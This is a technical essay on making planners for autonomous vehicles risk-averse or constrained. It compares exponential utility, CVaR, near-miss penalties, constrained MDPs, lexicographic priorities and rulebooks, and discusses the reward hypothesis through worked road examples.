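Inverse reward design makes a planner cautious because the written reward may be wrong. A designer may also want caution when the reward is right, because a policy with good average outcomes can still lead to disaster on a particular trip. People call this concern risk, but they use the word loosely. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (Wang and Chapman, 2021) cites definitions ranging from the possibility of injury to the "effect of uncertainty on objectives".

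On the road, risk can mean the 0.001 probability of crashing on a fast segment. It can also mean the spread of returns. With C = 1,000, a fast crossing returns −10 on most trips and about −1,005 on a few. Most people would also call it risky to drive half a second behind a lorry, even if nothing has happened yet.

A standard planner compares only average returns, so it fully accounts for the probability of a crash but ignores how widely returns vary around the average. Being close behind a lorry incurs no penalty unless the designer adds one, but that state still has a low value if it often leads to crashes.

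### Two measures that count the spread

Suppose the vehicle can take either a guaranteed loss of 10 or a 0.001 chance of losing 10,000. Both have an expected loss of 10, so a standard planner ranks them equally. A risk-averse planner ranks the guaranteed loss as better, by a margin that depends on the risk measure it uses.

Howard and Matheson introduced exponential utility to MDPs in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). It converts an uncertain total loss L into the certain loss that is equally bad:

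(1/θ) · ln E[exp(θL)]

The coefficient θ sets the degree of risk aversion. With θ = 0.001, a loss of 10,000 becomes exp(10), or about 22,026, and no loss becomes 1. The average is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 22,026 = 23.03, and its logarithm is 3.137. Dividing by θ gives about 3,137, so the gamble is as bad as a certain loss of that amount.

Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, note that for small θ this is close to the expected loss plus θ/2 times the variance. Here that approximation gives only 60, because the possible loss is far too large for it to be accurate.

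Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean loss over the worst fraction α of outcomes, where the designer chooses α. Here the worst 1% of outcomes consists of the 0.1% that lose 10,000 and another 0.9% that lose nothing, so the mean loss is 1,000. Value at risk, an older measure, is only the smallest loss in that worst fraction. At the 1% level it is zero, so a planner using it would take the gamble.

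| Measure | Certain loss of 10 | 0.001 chance of losing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10 | 10 |
| Exponential utility, θ = 0.001 | 10 | 3,137 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Value at risk, 1% | 10 | 0 |
| Worst case | 10 | 10,000 |

The scale of the rewards affects how cautious the planner is under exponential utility, but not under CVaR. If the designer divides every reward by 10 and keeps θ the same, exponential utility compares a certain loss of 1 with a gamble as bad as losing 1.7, so the planner is far less cautious.

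But CVaR can stop distinguishing between safe and dangerous policies when it covers too small a share of the worst outcomes. On the ten-segment road with C = 1,000, the worst 1% of trips lose 119 on average if the vehicle drives slowly throughout and 1,001 if it drives fast, so slow driving is better. For the worst 0.1%, the averages are 1,010.6 for slow driving and 1,010.0 for fast. About one in a thousand slow trips ends in a crash, so the worst 0.1% consists almost entirely of crashes under either policy. The measure then does not reflect that fast driving causes ten times as many crashes, and it favors fast driving because the vehicle spends fewer steps on the road before it crashes. A planner that considers only the worst case would drive fast for the same reason.

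### Keeping a running total

The Bellman equation can't optimise CVaR over the original states, because whether a loss of 30 falls in the worst 1% depends on how much the vehicle has already lost. The usual solution, as in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* by Bäuerle and Rieder (2014), is to add the accumulated loss to the state. For CVaR, it relies on this formula:

CVaR = min over t of { t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / α }

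For a fixed threshold t, the planner minimises the expected amount by which the loss exceeds t. If the state records the loss so far, the designer can express this objective as a reward at the end of the run, and ordinary value iteration solves the problem. The planner then picks the best t.

A single reward at the end gives a learner little guidance. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) spreads that reward over the run. The state tracks how much more loss can occur before the threshold is reached, and each step counts only the loss beyond that amount. If 20 remains, a loss of 30 counts as 10.

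In a test on a small grid, a robot lost 1 unit of reward for each step and 10 for each crater. When α fell to between 0.6 and 0.5, the robot switched from a short corridor to a longer route with fewer craters.

Even this small problem used 5,000 values for the allowance, which multiplies the number of states by 5,000. The aircraft model would grow from 10 million states to 50 billion. The accuracy guarantee is also weak for small tails. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.01, using 5,000 values guarantees only that the error is at most about four times the greatest possible loss, which is too loose to be useful. In the experiments, though, the upper and lower estimates converged as the grid became finer. The road example is much easier because a trip that hasn't crashed has lost a whole number of steps, at most 20.

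*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) combines the same running total with a planner that computes the whole distribution of returns. The method works for CVaR, expected utilities and other goals. A related learning agent could finish the video game Pong with any requested score within a range.

An alternative that appears to need less computation tracks the current risk level, which always lies between 0 and 1. Several papers claimed that it finds the best policy if the grid is fine enough. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) disproved this for CVaR with a small counterexample in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. The method lets the planner choose its actions after the calculation has distributed risk between states, but a real policy has to be fixed beforehand.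 In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) added an MDP in which no single policy of this kind is best for every starting risk level, and recommended training a separate policy for each. Neither result affects planners that track the accumulated loss.

Without discounting, a planner that uses exponential utility doesn't need to keep a running total of losses, because past losses multiply exp(θL) by the same factor for every available action and so don't affect the choice. With discounting, the best policy may change over time. *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason such problems are hard to solve.

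### Plans that change on the way

Suppose the vehicle meets fog on one trip in a hundred and loses nothing on the others. In fog it can wait, which always loses 20, or carry on, with a 0.001 chance of losing 10,000. Before departure, the worst 1% of trips are the foggy ones. Their mean loss is 20 if the vehicle waits and 10 if it carries on, so carrying on is the better plan by this measure. But if the planner solves the problem again once the vehicle is in fog, the worst 1% of outcomes from carrying on have a mean loss of 1,000, so the vehicle waits.

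A planner that keeps the original threshold and running total will stick to the first plan. The designer still has to decide whether that plan is right, because anyone who joins the trip in the fog and applies the same measure will disagree with it. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, later measures can be constructed to make a given policy optimal at every stage. In the fog, expected loss would work as the later measure. However, such measures can't justify the policy, because they are chosen to fit it.

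Exponential utility has the same problem with discounting. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz give an example, from Jaquette (1976), of repeated choices between a safer gamble and one with a higher average. The best plan is to take the safer gamble once and the higher-average gamble every time after that, because discounting shrinks the later stakes and exponential utility is almost risk-neutral when stakes are small. A planner that started fresh at the second choice would take the safer gamble again.

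Applying CVaR separately at every step avoids such reversals, but the result can differ from the CVaR of the whole trip. Suppose a trip has a 1% chance of fog, and fog brings a 1% chance of a crash that loses 10,000. The expected loss is 1, and the worst 1% of trips lose 100 on average. Applied step by step, CVaR first values the foggy state at −10,000, because the worst 1% of outcomes there are crashes. It then gives the whole trip the same value, because fog is the worst 1% of outcomes at the first step. Muni and colleagues say this approach often makes policies too conservative.

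Without discounting, the step-by-step and whole-trip versions are equivalent for exponential utility, but the fog example shows that they aren't for CVaR. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's statement that the two versions are equivalent without discounting therefore doesn't extend to CVaR. CVaR is a coherent risk measure that depends only on the distribution of losses. According to Shapiro and Li, the mean and the worst case are the only measures of this kind for which the two versions agree.

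### Risk aversion or a larger penalty

Muni and colleagues motivate their work with a self-driving car that improves its average travel time by accepting a small collision probability. A standard planner accepts that risk only if C is too low, and the designer can raise C. For a single kind of rare harm, risk aversion often has the same effect as raising C. On the road with C = 1,000, exponential utility with θ = 0.001 makes the vehicle drive slowly, as a standard planner would with a penalty of about 1,718. CVaR at the 1% level acts roughly like a penalty of 100,000, as long as crashes remain rarer than 1%. A larger penalty is easier to compute than risk aversion, and easier to check because the designer can compare it with the price of an injury.

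A penalty based on the value of a statistical life may already include risk aversion, because that value reflects how much people dislike small risks. Making the planner risk-averse as well would then count some of that dislike twice.

The case for risk neutrality is strongest for a fleet. Suppose a million independent trips each carry the 0.001 chance of losing 10,000. The average loss is 10 per trip, and even in the worst 1% of cases it is just under 11. If each vehicle instead minimises its own CVaR, it will accept a guaranteed loss of up to 1,000 to avoid the gamble, and the fleet could lose nearly a hundred times as much in total. Applying exponential utility to the whole fleet doesn't make it less cautious, because the equivalent guaranteed losses of independent trips add up. The planner would treat a million trips as equivalent to a guaranteed loss of 3.1 billion, although the actual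 total would almost certainly be between 9 and 11 million.

This argument assumes that crashes are independent, but vehicles that run the same policy share its faults. If the 0.001 is instead the chance of a software fault that makes every vehicle crash, the fleet loses either nothing or 10 billion, and the worst 1% of outcomes is as bad per trip as it was for one vehicle. Averaging also doesn't help someone with a single irreplaceable machine, such as a planetary rover.

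Risk aversion can also protect against wrong probabilities, a connection described in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). CVaR at the 1% level gives the same result as letting an opponent make any outcome up to 100 times as likely as in the model. The 0.001 chance becomes 0.1, and the expected loss becomes 1,000. This is a reasonable precaution if engineers doubt their crash probabilities to that extent. Doubt about one particular probability is a reason to correct it rather than use CVaR, which distorts all of them.

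CVaR is also sensitive to errors in the far tail. Shapiro and Li prove that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can change CVaR by any amount, if the added outcome is bad enough. For example, adding a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion raises the expected loss by 1,000 and CVaR at the 1% level by about 100,000. Some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage because it means CVaR takes very large losses into account. But the policy can then depend on the designer's guess about the worst outcome.

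For a fleet with a well-tested model, a larger crash penalty seems the better choice, but it can't express every preference about how much outcomes vary. For example, a passenger with a train to catch may prefer a trip that always takes 20 steps to one that takes 10 or 30 with equal probability. The designer can handle that case by adding a state for missing the train, but some risk-sensitive aims provably can't be expressed by any reward on states.

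### Penalties on near misses

Designers often penalise states that tend to come before a crash, such as those with a small gap or a short time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed). An exact planner with a correct model doesn't need this penalty, because the state's value already includes the expected loss from crashes. If 5% of visits to a small-gap state end in a crash and the crash penalty C is 1,120, that expected loss is 56.

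An extra penalty of 50 brings the total to 106, which gives a crash from a small gap an effective penalty of 2,120. The penalty for a crash on unseen ice is still 1,120, so the planner would now accept almost two crashes on ice to prevent one from a small gap. *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights* (2024) uses a reward of this kind, subtracting one term for anticipated driving risk and another for collisions. The distortion grows as the warning sign becomes a weaker predictor of crashes. If only 0.5% of small gaps end in a crash, the same extra penalty of 50 gives each of those crashes an effective penalty of 11,120.

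The warning sign may also be a poor proxy for danger. Time to collision, for example, is infinite for two cars driving 5 metres apart on a motorway at the same speed, although the one behind couldn't stop in time if the one in front braked hard. A car approaching a queue at 10 metres per second from 30 metres away has a time to collision of three seconds, but its driver may be braking normally.

Even so, penalties on near misses can be useful when the solver isn't exact. If each sampled future has a 0.001 probability of a crash, a planner that samples 100 futures has about a 90% chance of sampling no crashes. If near misses are fifty times as common, the sample will include at least one more than 99% of the time. Near-miss penalties also help a learner, which would otherwise drive about 1,000 fast segments for each crash it learns from. Some forms of reward shaping can add such guidance without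 changing the optimal policy.

Some near misses are themselves harmful. A car that passes within centimetres of a cyclist frightens the cyclist, and the designer should give that fright a separate penalty.

Impact speed determines how serious a crash is. With a fixed crash penalty, braking gains nothing when a collision is unavoidable, and the −1 reward per step slightly favours not braking. A penalty that grows with the square of the impact speed fixes this. If it is 1,120 at 10 metres per second, it is 4,480 at 20, so braking is worthwhile even when the crash is certain. Penalising high speed in every state would discourage fast driving even on an empty road.

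### A risk-aware driving reward

*Balancing Progress and Safety*, by Abouelazm and colleagues, ranks driving objectives, starting with traffic rules and progress, followed by driving style (a steady speed near the lane centre) and comfort. It ranks a near-miss penalty for risky situations alongside progress.

The measure gives half its weight to a geometric term and half to a dynamic term that depends on how the vehicles are moving. For cars ahead, oncoming cars and obstacles, the dynamic term uses an ellipse around the danger. The ellipse's length is based on the worst case, in which the vehicle speeds up for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently while the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. With the settings used, a vehicle at its top speed of 6 metres per second should stay 7.4 metres behind a car moving at the same speed and 9.7 metres from a stationary obstacle. The dynamic term therefore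 detects close following that time to collision misses.

For crossing traffic, the penalty depends on time to collision. It is 0 at seven seconds or more, 0.3 at 3.5 seconds and 1 at 0.7 seconds or less. Only the most dangerous neighbour counts at each step.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained a learner in the driving simulator CARLA on seven junctions without traffic lights, then tested it on three others. The simplest reward, which covered only rules and progress, led to collisions in 42.5% to 61.9% of runs, depending on traffic. The table compares the reward that adds style and comfort with the full reward, which also includes the risk term.

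| Traffic density | Collisions, no risk term | Collisions, full reward | Left the road, no risk term | Left the road, full reward | Success, no risk term | Success, full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 19.6% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
| 0.75 | 53.9% | 30.5% | 0.1% | 8.9% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| 1.0 | 62.7% | 38.8% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 36.3% | 48.4% |

The abstract reports a 21% average reduction in collisions, which matches the table if it means percentage points. The relative reduction is about 40%. In the lightest traffic, the vehicle's average speed rose from 3.26 to 3.47 metres per second, so slowing down doesn't fully explain the reduction.

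But leaving the road became much more common, which offsets almost half of the reduction in collisions. Abouelazm and colleagues call this a necessary tradeoff between keeping a safe distance and completing the task. It could also result from rewarding a proxy, because swerving off the road increases the distance to other vehicles. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what is beside the road, such as an empty verge or a pavement full of people.

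The experiment also doesn't show that the early warning caused the improvement. The risk term increases the overall penalty for dangerous driving, and a larger collision penalty would do that too, but Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test one. They left the distance to the car ahead out of the comfort term because the risk term already covered it, so it wasn't counted twice.

The highway-env developers take the opposite view and rely on the collision term alone to produce safe distances. This works for an exact planner if the model correctly describes how the car ahead brakes. Suppose following closely saves one step, the car ahead brakes hard on one trip in 500, and half of those cases end in a collision. Following closely then adds 0.001 to the crash probability, so with C = 1,120 the planner keeps its distance. If the model instead has the car braking hard on one trip in 2,000, the added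 probability is 0.00025 and the planner follows closely. If the car ahead never brakes in the model, no collision penalty will make the planner leave a gap for it. A gap penalty would, but correcting the model also lets the planner calculate how large the gap needs to be.

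## Limits and priorities in place of a single sum

A designer who can't justify a particular penalty for a crash may still know how many crashes would be too many. A constrained MDP uses that number as a limit B on expected total harm, and the planner maximises expected task reward among the policies that stay within it. Time and harm keep their own units, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many minutes a crash is worth.

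Suppose the road vehicle may crash on at most 500 of every 100,000 trips, so B = 0.005. Driving fast throughout causes 996 crashes and breaks the limit. Driving slowly throughout causes 100 and leaves most of the allowance unused, so the best policy mixes fast and slow driving.

### Solving for frequencies

The ordinary Bellman equation can't find this policy, because the risk the vehicle may take on one segment depends on the risk it takes on the others. The usual method works with state-action frequencies instead. Write x(s, a) for the expected number of times per run that the vehicle takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted if γ is below 1. Total reward and total harm are both weighted sums of these frequencies, so the planner can solve a linear program:

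maximise Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ B

and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) · x(s′, a′)

Here r is the task reward, c is the harm, μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and no frequency can be negative. The last line means that the vehicle acts in a state exactly as often as it starts or arrives there. The policy chooses action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the total for s.

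The road has 20 unknown frequencies (fast and slow on each segment), ten balance equations and one limit. Such a linear program has an optimal solution with no more non-zero unknowns than constraints, here eleven. Each of the ten segments needs at least one non-zero frequency, so at most one segment in that solution uses both speeds. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives the general rule that with n limits, an optimal policy needs random choice in at most n states.

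Under the best policy for B = 0.005, the vehicle drives fast on the first four segments, slowly with probability 0.54 on the fifth, and slowly on the last five. This policy uses the whole allowance and takes 15.5 steps on average. Without random choice, the vehicle has to drive slowly on six segments, which takes 15.9 steps and causes 459 crashes per 100,000 trips.

### The multiplier as a penalty

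The Lagrangian turns the limit back into a price. It subtracts a charge for exceeding the limit from the task reward:

E[task reward] − λ · (E[harm] − B)

The multiplier λ can't be negative. For any fixed λ, the term λB is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian is the same as solving an ordinary MDP with a penalty of λ per unit of harm. In the road example, λ is therefore the same as C. The right value for this limit is about 1,121.7, at which fast and slow driving are equally good on the fifth segment.

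The multiplier also measures how much a tighter limit lengthens the average trip. Allowing one fewer crash per 100,000 trips adds about 0.011 steps to the average trip. With one-minute steps and the transport department's dollar value of time, a designer who chose the limit of 500 has in effect valued a crash at about $408. Few people would have chosen that value deliberately, so the multiplier is worth computing even if the designer prefers to think in limits.

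Limits and penalties also lead to different behavior when conditions change. If rain doubles both crash probabilities, each slow segment prevents twice as many crashes for the same delay. With C fixed at 1,121.7, the vehicle then drives slowly throughout and crashes on 200 of every 100,000 trips. With the limit fixed at 500, it still drives fast on one or two segments and reaches the limit, even though preventing each crash now takes half the delay.

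Computing the best multiplier and using it as the penalty in an ordinary planner can fail. Szepesvári shows this with a two-state example. In the left state, the agent can stay, which gives 0, or move right, which gives a task reward of +1 but a second reward of −1. In the right state, it can only stay, which gives +1 on both. The second reward must average at least 0, and only the first step counts (γ = 0).

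Suppose three quarters of runs start on the left. An agent that always stays there earns an average task reward of 0.25. One that always moves earns 1, but its second reward averages −0.5, which breaks the limit. The best policy is to move on one third of the runs that start on the left. The second reward then averages exactly 0, and the task reward averages 0.5, twice what the agent earns by always staying.

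With a multiplier of λ, moving right is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves if λ is below 1 and always stays if λ is above 1. At λ = 1, the best multiplier, both actions and every mixture of them are equally good, so the combined reward does not favour moving one third of the time. A single reward always has a deterministic optimal policy, and a standard solver will return one. Here, one deterministic policy breaks the limit and the other gives up half the achievable reward.

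The agent needs to choose randomly only if more than half of the runs, but not all of them, start on the left. If every run starts there, it has to stay, and if at most half do, it can always move. The best policy depends on where the runs start because the problem is constrained. In an ordinary MDP, one policy is best from every starting state. Here, the runs that start on the right meet the constraint with a margin, which lets the agent move in runs that start on the left.

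Many learning algorithms raise the multiplier when harm exceeds the limit and lower it otherwise. Szepesvári argues that the multiplier has to change faster than the policy, and that nearly all papers that update the two at different speeds do the reverse. In his small simulation, the reversed version kept swinging between the two deterministic policies. The version he recommends converged, though slowly and with oscillations, and he had not seen a complete proof that it works in general. Limits don't guarantee safety during learning either, since the constrained methods in the *ROSARL* tests still failed often.

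### When a penalty can replace a limit

A designer may still prefer a penalty, because ordinary planners are simpler and more widely available. On the road, a penalty reproduces the constrained optimum exactly in three cases:

- The limit makes no difference. A limit of 1,000 crashes per 100,000 trips allows fast driving throughout, so the penalty can be zero.
- The limit equals the harm done by a deterministic policy that is best for some penalty. For example, driving slowly on the last five segments causes about 549 crashes, and it is the best policy for any C between about 1,119.6 and 1,121.7.
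- The limit equals the lowest achievable harm. Any C above 1,130 then makes the vehicle drive slowly throughout.

For any other limit, the designer can find the multiplier, compute the two tied policies and mix them in the right proportion, or take the safer of the two and leave part of the allowance unused. On the road, the safer policy takes less than half a step longer than the mixture, but Szepesvári notes that the loss from ruling out random choice can be as large as the whole difference between the best and worst policies.

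He also explains why a designer might still rule it out. If a random number determines how a car behaves, the behaviour is harder to reproduce or explain, and it is harder to hold someone accountable for it. Recording the seed of a pseudorandom generator makes the behaviour reproducible, but no easier to explain to an injured passenger.

Without random choice, some good policies are out of reach of any penalty. Suppose a vehicle has three routes:

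| Route | Steps | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10 | 1% |
| Main road | 16 | 0.6% |
| Back road | 20 | 0.1% |

If the limit is 0.6%, the main road is the fastest single route allowed. But the motorway is better than the main road for any C below 1,500, and the back road is better than the main road for any C above 800, so no value of C makes the main road the best choice. A designer who keeps raising the penalty until the vehicle obeys the limit will end up on the back road, which is four steps slower. In such cases, the designer should give the planner the limit directly instead of searching for an equivalent penalty.

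### Safe on average

A limit on average harm does not restrict how that harm is distributed. In the road example, the vehicle could choose one speed at random before each departure and keep it for the whole trip, driving fast on 45% of trips and slowly on the rest. This also causes 500 crashes per 100,000 trips and takes only 0.02 steps longer on average than the best policy, but almost half the passengers face ten times the risk of the others.

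This matters to a passenger, though it may not matter to an insurer that pays for all the crashes. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar distinction between judging the average outcome of many runs and judging each run and then averaging the judgments. The two can require different algorithms.

The difference is clearest for harms that can happen several times in one run, such as passing cyclists too closely. Suppose one vehicle makes exactly one close pass on every trip, while another makes none on 95 trips out of 100 and 20 on each of the other five. Both average one close pass per trip. The table uses the definitions from *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025), with a limit of one close pass.

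| Kind of limit | Requirement | Does the uneven vehicle comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The average total is at most 1 | Yes |
| Chance | The total exceeds 1 on at most a share δ of trips | Only if δ is at least 5% |
| Almost-sure | The total never exceeds 1 | No |

A chance constraint has a flaw too, because it limits how often bad trips happen but not how bad they are. If δ is 5%, the uneven vehicle complies whether it makes 20 close passes on its bad trips or 200. An almost-sure constraint avoids this problem but is often impossible to meet, since, for example, no driving policy can rule out a crash.

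If a crash ends the run, the expected number of crashes equals the probability of a crash, so an expectation limit and a chance constraint are equivalent. The designer then has to divide trips into groups to keep crash risk from being spread unevenly across them, for example by setting a separate limit for foggy trips.

Each kind of limit also has an "anytime" version, which must hold at every step instead of only at the end. This matters when a total can fall as well as rise. A delivery robot that recharges on the way may finish within its energy limit even though its plan would have emptied the battery halfway through the trip.

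### The computing cost

Linear programming solves the expectation version efficiently if the policy may choose actions at random. McMahan notes that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with one limit, and that with two limits, even finding one that meets both is NP-hard. Problems with limits other than expectation limits remain hard even when the policy may choose at random.

Szepesvári explains the mathematician Eugene Feinberg's two-limit result. Suppose the agent earns 1 each time it leaves its starting place. A designer can then set a lower and an upper limit on its discounted total that force it to return after exactly as many steps as there are places. A deterministic agent can do this only by visiting every place once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a classic NP-hard problem.

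McMahan's algorithm therefore allows the policy to exceed each limit by a small amount ε, and finds a policy at least as good as the best one that obeys the limits. It gives the agent a budget for future harm. At each step, the agent chooses an action and sets a budget for each state that might come next. For an expectation limit, the immediate harm plus the average of these future budgets must not exceed the current budget. Rounding the budgets keeps the number of possibilities manageable.

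For a fixed number of limits, the running time is polynomial, meaning it grows as a power of the problem's size rather than exponentially. This was the first such result for chance constraints, for deterministic policies under several expectation limits, and for combinations of different kinds of limit. It matters more in theory than as a practical method for large models. With one limit, the bound on the running time grows with the sixth power of the number of states, which is 10⁴² for the 10-million-state aircraft model. The bound also grows with 1/ε³. If the limit is one crash in 1,000 trips, ε should be no more than about one in 10,000, which multiplies the bound by a trillion.

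### Safety first, then time

Another way to avoid a common unit is to rank the objectives. In a lexicographic MDP, the planner optimises the most important objective first and uses the next one only to choose between policies that are equally good on the first. The success-first rule for dead ends works this way.

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) adds rankings that can depend on the state and a slack for each objective, which is the amount the planner may give up on that objective to improve the next. The algorithm runs value iteration for the first objective, keeps the actions in each state that are close enough to the best, and then runs value iteration for the second objective using only those actions.

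They tested it on street maps of ten US cities. The car could drive itself only on roads with a speed limit of at least 30 miles per hour. An attentive driver became tired with probability 0.1 at each transition. The planner put travel time first when the driver was attentive, with ten seconds of slack, and put avoiding manual driving first when the driver was tired, with no slack. On a map of part of Boston, the policy took the direct route while the driver was attentive and a longer route that the car drove itself once the driver was tired. The computation took between 1.1 and 4.4 times as long as ordinary value iteration with a weighted sum.

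The algorithm can reject choices that the total slack would allow. To guarantee a total loss of at most δ, it allows a loss of only (1 − γ)δ at each decision. With γ = 0.99, ten seconds of slack become a tenth of a second per decision, so the planner would reject a single five-second detour even though the total allows two. Wray and colleagues say that users can relax this bound in practice.

On the road, slack at each decision gives almost no control. Driving any segment fast adds very nearly 0.0009 to the crash probability. If the slack per decision is clearly less than that, the vehicle drives slowly everywhere, and if it is 0.0009 or more, it drives fast everywhere. A constrained MDP can express a limit of 500 crashes, but this kind of slack can't. Wray and colleagues accept that constrained MDPs may be more general, and present their model as a compromise between expressive power and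 computing time.

### Why strict priority can stop the vehicle

Taken literally, strict priority for safety rules out almost all movement. Like an enormous crash penalty, it makes the planner cancel the trip, however valuable, or crawl if it can't cancel. Wray and colleagues object more mildly that a strict order is "too rigid" because it rules out even a minimal risk in return for a large saving.

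Slack weakens the priority, but the designer then has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Another option is to treat all policies below some crash probability as equally safe and pick the fastest of them. This is a constrained MDP again, and the designer still has to choose the crash probability.

That number may also be wrong for an unusual case. Vamplew and colleagues describe a mining company that has promised to deliver a fixed amount of ore. A constraint would make the planner always keep the promise, even though the managers might break it for a large enough find. But the managers may not know what price to put on the damage to the company's reputation. Vamplew and colleagues suggest computing the best policy for each of a range of prices and letting the managers choose among the results. In the road example, this would produce a menu of eleven policies, from no slow segments to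 ten, each with its travel time and crash rate. People may find it easier to choose from a menu than to set a penalty or a limit in advance.

### Rulebooks for vehicles

Rankings have appealed to engineers of self-driving cars because traffic rules often conflict and drivers know which ones matter more. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the approach used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. Each rule is a function that scores how badly a possible course of events violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook ranks the rules but can leave some pairs unranked. One course of events is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

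The scores matter because the car may have to break a rule. If the speed-limit rule only records whether the car ever exceeded 45 km/h, then once the car has broken it, slowing down again doesn't improve its score. A better score multiplies the time spent above the limit by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies as the score, so that the car brakes even when it can't avoid a crash. A constrained MDP has no solution if every policy breaks its limit, but a planner using a rulebook can still choose the least bad policy.

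A car that meets an obstacle partly blocking its lane can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. If the rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest, stopping is the worst choice. But if it doesn't rank leaving enough room against staying in the lane, it doesn't decide between the other two options. Engineers can settle that ranking later or leave it to local rules, without changing the rest. In tests on the company's research car, the planned path crossed the boundary when clearance ranked higher and stayed in the lane when lane keeping did.

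Another test shows that ranking fault above severity can make a crash worse. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second with limited braking. It couldn't avoid both. With a single rule against collisions, it swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way, at a higher speed. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulation, not engineers, should set the safety and liability priorities after public debate.

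A rulebook with human safety at the top and progress near the bottom can still permit movement, because each rule scores a specific course of events. If the planner predicts that two paths will both avoid a collision, both score 0 on safety and the lower rules determine the choice. But this works only because the score ignores small probabilities. If the top rule used the expected energy transferred to people, nearly every path would have a slightly different score, and progress would almost never affect the choice. A planner for the road vehicle that predicts only the most likely outcome would drive fast on every segment, since a crash is never the most likely outcome.

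Rulebooks still use some weights. Censi and colleagues reported about 15 rules in the company's production code and estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups. Engineers can combine rules of equal rank into a weighted sum. In a test near a junction, the car's path depended on the weight given to smooth steering relative to the distance at which it changed lane. Ranking usefully confines such trade-offs to rules of similar importance, but someone still has to choose the weights within each group.

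### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

These alternatives are relevant to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is that everything we mean by "goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. Szepesvári considers this too limiting for problems with constraints. He still favours research on single rewards, because constrained methods can reuse the resulting algorithms.

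Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the claim requires. They treat a goal as a ranking of gambles over histories, where a history is everything that happens in a run. They prove that a reward on single transitions, with a discount factor that may vary between transitions, can represent the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

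- Completeness: the ranking compares any two gambles, though it may rate them as equal.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
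- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in their value by that event's discount factor.

The first four conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and they guarantee a number for each whole history. The fifth allows that number to be built from rewards that depend only on the latest transition. Without discounting, it means that someone who faces an equal chance of a good trip and a bad one doesn't care which trip begins with a ten-minute wait.

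Strict priority for safety violates continuity. If a designer prefers a fast, safe trip to a slow, safe one, and the slow trip to a crash, continuity requires that some gamble between the fast trip and the crash be exactly as good as the slow trip. A designer who puts safety first prefers the slow trip to every such gamble, however unlikely the crash.

A limit on an average violates independence, as a simplified version of an example by Bowling and colleagues shows. A reckless trip has a task reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, a cautious trip has 0 and +1, and the safety score must average at least 0. Fleet A, whose trips are half reckless and half cautious, meets the limit, so it ranks above fleet B, which is always reckless and breaks it. If each fleet then doubles its trips by adding only cautious ones, both meet the limit, but B ranks higher because its average task reward is 0.5 and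 A's is 0.25.

Critics of the hypothesis who regard average limits as legitimate goals have to answer this example. It seems odd that cautious trips in one town should make reckless driving acceptable in another. Averaging is easy to defend for a pollutant that spreads evenly through the air, because only the total matters, but passengers in the second town have good reason to object when crashes are averaged this way.

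Skalse and Abate (2023) reach more negative conclusions about the hypothesis in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. They ask when a single reward can rank all policies as a given goal does, without changing the states or actions. For several objectives, this is possible only if the goal amounts to a fixed weighted sum of them. A single reward therefore cannot express lexicographic rankings or limits, except in trivial cases such as a limit that every policy meets. For risk, they prove that if γ is at least 0.5, no reward's returns can be a curved function of another reward's returns across all conceivable histories. This rules out exponential utility, among others.

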